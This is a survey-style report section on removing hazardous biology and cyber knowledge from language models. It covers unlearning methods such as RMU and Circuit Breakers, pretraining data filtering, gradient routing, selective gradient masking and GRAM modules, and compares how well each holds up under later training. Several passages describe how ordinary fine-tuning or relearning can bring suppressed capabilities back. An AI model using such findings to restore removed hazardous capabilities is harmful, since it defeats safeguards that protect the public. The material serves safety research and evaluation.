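There seems to be no documented case in which routine repair of a released model brought back a capability that its developer had unlearned. The closest evidence comes from studies of public research checkpoints, such as the RMU model that regained most of its biology score after training on school mathematics. Researchers in those studies chose the later training to test its effects, not to fix a product.

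The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that repair doesn't bring back removed capabilities. To document a case, the developer would have to disclose that it used unlearning and test the model for the removed capability before and after the repair. Companies seldom publish even part of this, and Maier describes Moonshot's simple comparison of two versions as rare.

### Testing again after a change

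Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested versions it had deliberately trained to be more dangerous in biology and cyber security, and concluded that even these stayed below its threshold for high capability. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about later training. If the most dangerous version a well-equipped company can produce is below the threshold, ordinary repair probably won't take the model above it, and nobody has to predict which harmless text might weaken an edit.

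The approach works only while the model is fairly weak. It doesn't help with a model that is already above the threshold and has had a capability suppressed, because the risk then depends entirely on whether the suppression lasts. Open models have also improved a lot since August 2025, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's results show.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers changes that developers make to their own models. Signing is voluntary, and the safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. A signatory has to update its risk report if a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training. If the company made the change on purpose and plans to release the changed model, it has to finish the new assessment before release.

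This should catch a repair that visibly changes what a model can do. The weak point is the word "materially". A developer who trains a model on harmless text to regain a few points on MMLU may sincerely believe that nothing relevant to safety has changed. Only a hazard test would show otherwise, and the developer's belief makes that test seem unnecessary. The simplest remedy would be to treat any training after unlearning as a material change to the removed capability, however harmless the data.

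These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify someone else's model. Under guidelines the European Commission issued the same month, they generally take on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge summaries will use far less than that.

### One safeguard among several

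Li and colleagues suggest combining unlearning with controlled access, and never present unlearning as sufficient by itself. A company could serve an unlearned model to the public and give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the full one, so that defenders keep the knowledge they need. The company would have to verify who those users are and what they intend, which is also hard.

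This arrangement would also reduce the need for repair. If the people who need advanced virology can use the full model, the company can leave the public model's virology damaged, so it avoids training on the texts most likely to undo the edit. The company also controls every later change to the weights and can repeat the hazard tests after each one. None of this helps with open models, though Li and colleagues argue that unlearning still makes an open model less dangerous in the form people download.

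Barez and colleagues accept that unlearning can be one part of a broader system, but they doubt it can do much to control capabilities. Whether knowledge is dangerous often depends on who is asking and why, but an edit to the weights applies to everyone. Separate access for approved users answers part of this objection, but it doesn't address their other point, that a model may rebuild a capability from harmless knowledge. The Kimi K3.1 Pro results suggest they are largely right about this in cyber security. The argument is weaker for specialised biology, where a model can't work out every experimental result from a textbook.

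They also point out that developers will rarely unlearn just once, because people will discover new hazards. Each round of removal starts from a model that earlier rounds have already damaged. If every round removed 2% of the model's remaining general ability, ten rounds would remove about 18%. Repairing the model between rounds would limit that loss, but each repair could bring back anything removed so far, so the developer would have to repeat all the earlier hazard tests as well as the latest one.

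Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is best suited to deleting particular data, such as a person's records, and that researchers should look for other ways to control what models can do.

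## Models trained without the capability or with it kept separate

A developer can also control what a model learns in the first place. If the training data never included the dangerous material, or if the developer deletes all the weights that hold what the model learned from it, later harmless training should have nothing to restore. Researchers also need models like these for comparison when they test whether a capability has recovered.

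### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*, which first appeared in August 2025. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

Their filter first searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from scientific papers on hazardous biology. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which were more than 90% of the total. A classifier can then check the rest, so that harmless pages, such as advice to cover coughs, are kept even if they mention pathogens. The strong version of the filter skips this check and drops every document with two or more terms, about 8% of the main training text. The weak version adds the check in the last stage of training, where it drops about 5% of the documents instead of 9%.

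The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. When O'Brien and colleagues scored the text of each answer without showing the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Circuit Breakers, an activation-based method that Sondej and Yang also tested, lowered the score on multiple-choice questions more than filtering did. The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology, but they may have lost some ordinary biology knowledge, since many of the removed documents were harmless.

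O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on encyclopaedia text unrelated to the hazard. Circuit Breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' hazard scores didn't change. This is some of the clearest evidence that further training can recover hazardous knowledge, because the filtered models should have improved too if the text had taught the answers or made models better at taking tests. General repair is also an unlikely explanation, because Circuit Breakers had done little damage to general ability. Dang and colleagues' edits had withstood training on Wikipedia text, so whether such training undoes an edit seems to depend on the edit.

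The filtered models also resisted relearning when trained on up to about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subjects, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after training withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not much text, about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens used in the original training. They think finding good text to train on may be the greater obstacle to relearning, since making the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000.

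A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. These models did well on questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model reduced this ability, and the combination held up under more kinds of tests than either method alone. But if training on harmless data undoes Circuit Breakers in an ordinary model, it would presumably do the same in a filtered one, leaving only the protection from filtering.

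O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking skill may fall between the two, which would fit Kimi K3.1 Pro's high score after Moonshot's cuts.

Filtering the training data doesn't always remove a capability completely. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data reduced above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, while preserving useful abilities. For example, if chance is 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score about 45%. A repaired model would have to score above 45% to show recovery.

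### Gradient routing

Filtering depends on sorting documents correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A less strict filter would remove less harmless text but let more hazardous text through.

An alternative is to train the model on all the text but control which weights each passage can change. In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of those changes, depending on the passage, so that what the model learns from certain text collects in a chosen part of the network. The developer can then delete that part.

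Labelling a few examples can be enough to collect related knowledge in the same part of a model. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned about the word "California" to a single number among its activations. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number, although the researchers had not routed them there, an effect they call absorption. Because of absorption, a model may also store what it learns from unlabelled hazardous text in the removable part.

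In the main unlearning experiment, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories, routed parts of the stories that mention trees or forests to extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. The deletion also made the model worse at other stories, so they briefly trained it on those to repair it. When only some of the stories had labels, the method still removed the model's ability on forest stories better after the repair than every alternative tested, including filtering. The repair may have brought back some knowledge, but evidently not enough to cancel the removal.

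### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version in December 2025, called selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small share of the weights for the hazardous subject. How the model then trains on a passage depends on its label:

| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved only |
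| Labelled harmless | All but the reserved | All but the reserved |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For hazardous text, the training program calculates the usual change to every weight but changes only a reserved set. For text labelled harmless, it sets the reserved weights to zero while the model makes its prediction, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

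The two-weight network from the theory section shows why this should leave little to repair. Suppose the second weight is reserved for the hazardous task. Harmless training sets the first weight to 1. Hazardous training can then change only the second weight, which also has to become 1 to give the correct hazardous output of 1.4:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4$$

Deleting the second weight leaves the harmless output at 1, so further harmless training changes nothing. The hazardous output falls to 0.8, which comes from the harmless skill alone.

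Shilov and colleagues first tested the method on models with 8 to 64 million weights, which learned from children's stories in English and Spanish and then had to lose their Spanish. To imitate labelling mistakes, the researchers left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. They measured how much Spanish the remaining weights had picked up from it:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens}}$$

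With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the largest model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. By this measure, filtering always has 100% leakage, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses. Larger models leaked less, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

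A more realistic test used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology was the hazardous subject, and Wikipedia's own article classifier, which makes mistakes, identified the biology articles. Shilov and colleagues compared this model with models trained on filtered data. The weak filter drops biology articles, and the strict one also drops medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table expresses each model's loss as the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss.

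| Knowledge | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| General | 95% | 110% | 115% |

The filtered models score above 100% on general knowledge because the training time saved on biology went to other articles. Masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it also reduced knowledge of neighbouring subjects more than the weak filter did. The skills closest to the hazard again declined most.

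Shilov and colleagues didn't need a repair stage after deletion. They attribute the 5% penalty in general knowledge to the masking during training. They did adjust all the models' output probabilities before measuring the loss, so that a few extremely unlikely words wouldn't make the removal look larger than it was.

The retraining test included biology text, so it measured relearning. To match the ordinary model on biology, the masked model needed about seven times as much retraining as a model unlearned with RMU, and about as much as the strictly filtered model. If its remaining weights had still held much biology, it should have learned faster than the filtered model. However, the masked model did improve faster at first than a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, before the two converged. Some of its biology may therefore have been easy to bring back, and harmless training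 might restore that part too.

Strict separation also makes the full model worse at biology, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep that model for approved users. With the settings that removed biology best, the model before deletion was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser settings raised this to 70%, but the model then kept more biology after deletion, 12% instead of 1%.

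### GRAM and its removable modules

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, is designed for that use. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published in July, add small modules to each layer of a model, one for each kind of dual-use knowledge. The main part of the layer, the core, is always active, and the developer can switch each module on or off:

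$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the activations entering and leaving the layer, $E_i$ is module $i$'s computation, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The four modules cover virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stands in for specialised code. Since each module can be on or off, one training run yields $2^4 = 16$ configurations, whereas filtering would require training a separate model for each configuration.

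When the model trains on virology text, it predicts using both the core and the virology module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the work, describes the core as frozen during this training, so that only the module learns. In the paper's realistic experiments, though, the core also learned from about half of the dual-use text. On general text, the core always learns, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on.

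How much the core learns from dual-use text affects how much of the capability remains after deletion. Roland and colleagues varied this in models trained on children's stories, where certain story topics stood in for dangerous knowledge. They report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. After deletion, the ratio on the removed topics was 0.69 when the core had learned nothing from those stories and 0.89 when it had learned from all of them. Brief retraining on the topics raised these figures to 0.78 and 0.97. Letting the core learn from everything improved general performance, but the model soon regained nearly all of the removed ability.

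With intermediate settings, GRAM closely matched filtering on the same kind of stories, but MaxEnt did not. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about the forget set.

| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

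The filtered models were never trained on stories about the removed topics, so their rise of 0.09 must come from new learning. GRAM rose by the same amount, which suggests that deletion left little to recover. MaxEnt ended well above both, probably because its weights still held much of what the unlearning had hidden. The ratios are high even for the filtered models because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English.

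Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 800 million weights trained on web pages, code and scientific papers. They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering across that range, and the gap between what the models kept and what they lost widened with size. A simpler method, which trains a model on general text alone and then adds a small set of weights for each subject, did about as well. But these sets interfered with one another when several were active, while GRAM's modules did not.

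GRAM's clearest advantage came when Roland and colleagues withheld half the labels. On unlabelled text, GRAM uses and updates the core and all the modules. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Roland and colleagues think absorption explains the result, but they haven't tested this directly.

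Whether deleting modules damages a GRAM model's general performance depends on how often general text activated them during training. In the story models, if general text never activated a module, general performance was 0.98 with every module deleted and only 0.87 with one left on. If general text always activated one, the core came to depend on the modules, and deleting them lowered general performance to 0.79, so a developer would have to repair the model. At intermediate settings, performance was about 0.93 with or without a module, so the model needed little repair. Anthropic likewise reports that deleting modules from the larger model didn't degrade general performance.

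None of this shows that the separation would survive later routine training. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how GRAM interacts with the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, which could strengthen the separation or weaken it. If the core has learned little from dual-use text, training on harmless data should have little to recover, but a direct test would be stronger evidence than this inference. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models.

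The cyber security result is also narrower than it sounds, because the module learned from research papers on security and related subjects, and the researchers measured how well the model predicted such papers. Programming stayed in the core, so deleting the module might leave much of the ability to find flaws in software. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate capabilities that overlap this much.

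### Filtered protein models

Filtering may offer little protection against someone who has the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, shows this in models that learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and these models learn to fill in hidden parts of the chain. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

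Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse on those proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The loss on viral proteins was greater in larger models. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, the rank correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

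Most of the average drop in performance came from one group, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had handled best. The tests also measure skill with viral proteins in general, and nobody has established how that skill relates to actual danger.

Harmless training can raise a filtered model's score even when there is no removed capability to restore. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, and its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. This was not recovery, because the model had never seen a viral protein. It had become better at predicting mutations in general, and some of that improvement carried over to viral ones. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank by only about a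 fifth, from about 0.116 to 0.091. If the filtered model had been an unlearned one, a researcher without a similarly trained control could easily have reported that 63% of the removed capability came back.

Training the filtered models on the removed viral families restored almost all of the lost performance with modest resources, though larger models needed more. This is relearning, since the data contained exactly what the filter had removed. UNDO and other methods that come close to matching a filtered model can't prevent it either, because even a model never trained on a subject can learn it from new data.

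Anyone with data that teaches a capability can train it into a model, so it makes little difference to them whether the capability was deleted, suppressed or never there. The distinction matters more for predicting who can bring a capability back. A hospital repairing a model could restore a suppressed capability without knowing it, but the model is unlikely to relearn a deleted one by accident as long as the repair data excludes the removed material.

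Restricting access to data can help if a filtered model has to relearn a subject from scratch, but it can't stop a model from recovering the capability by training on harmless text. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. But Maiwald and colleagues found that when they filtered out only some viral families, the loss was largely limited to those families, so the models weren't using related viruses to make up for the missing data. They see this as encouraging for controls on the data needed to train models for dual-use tasks.
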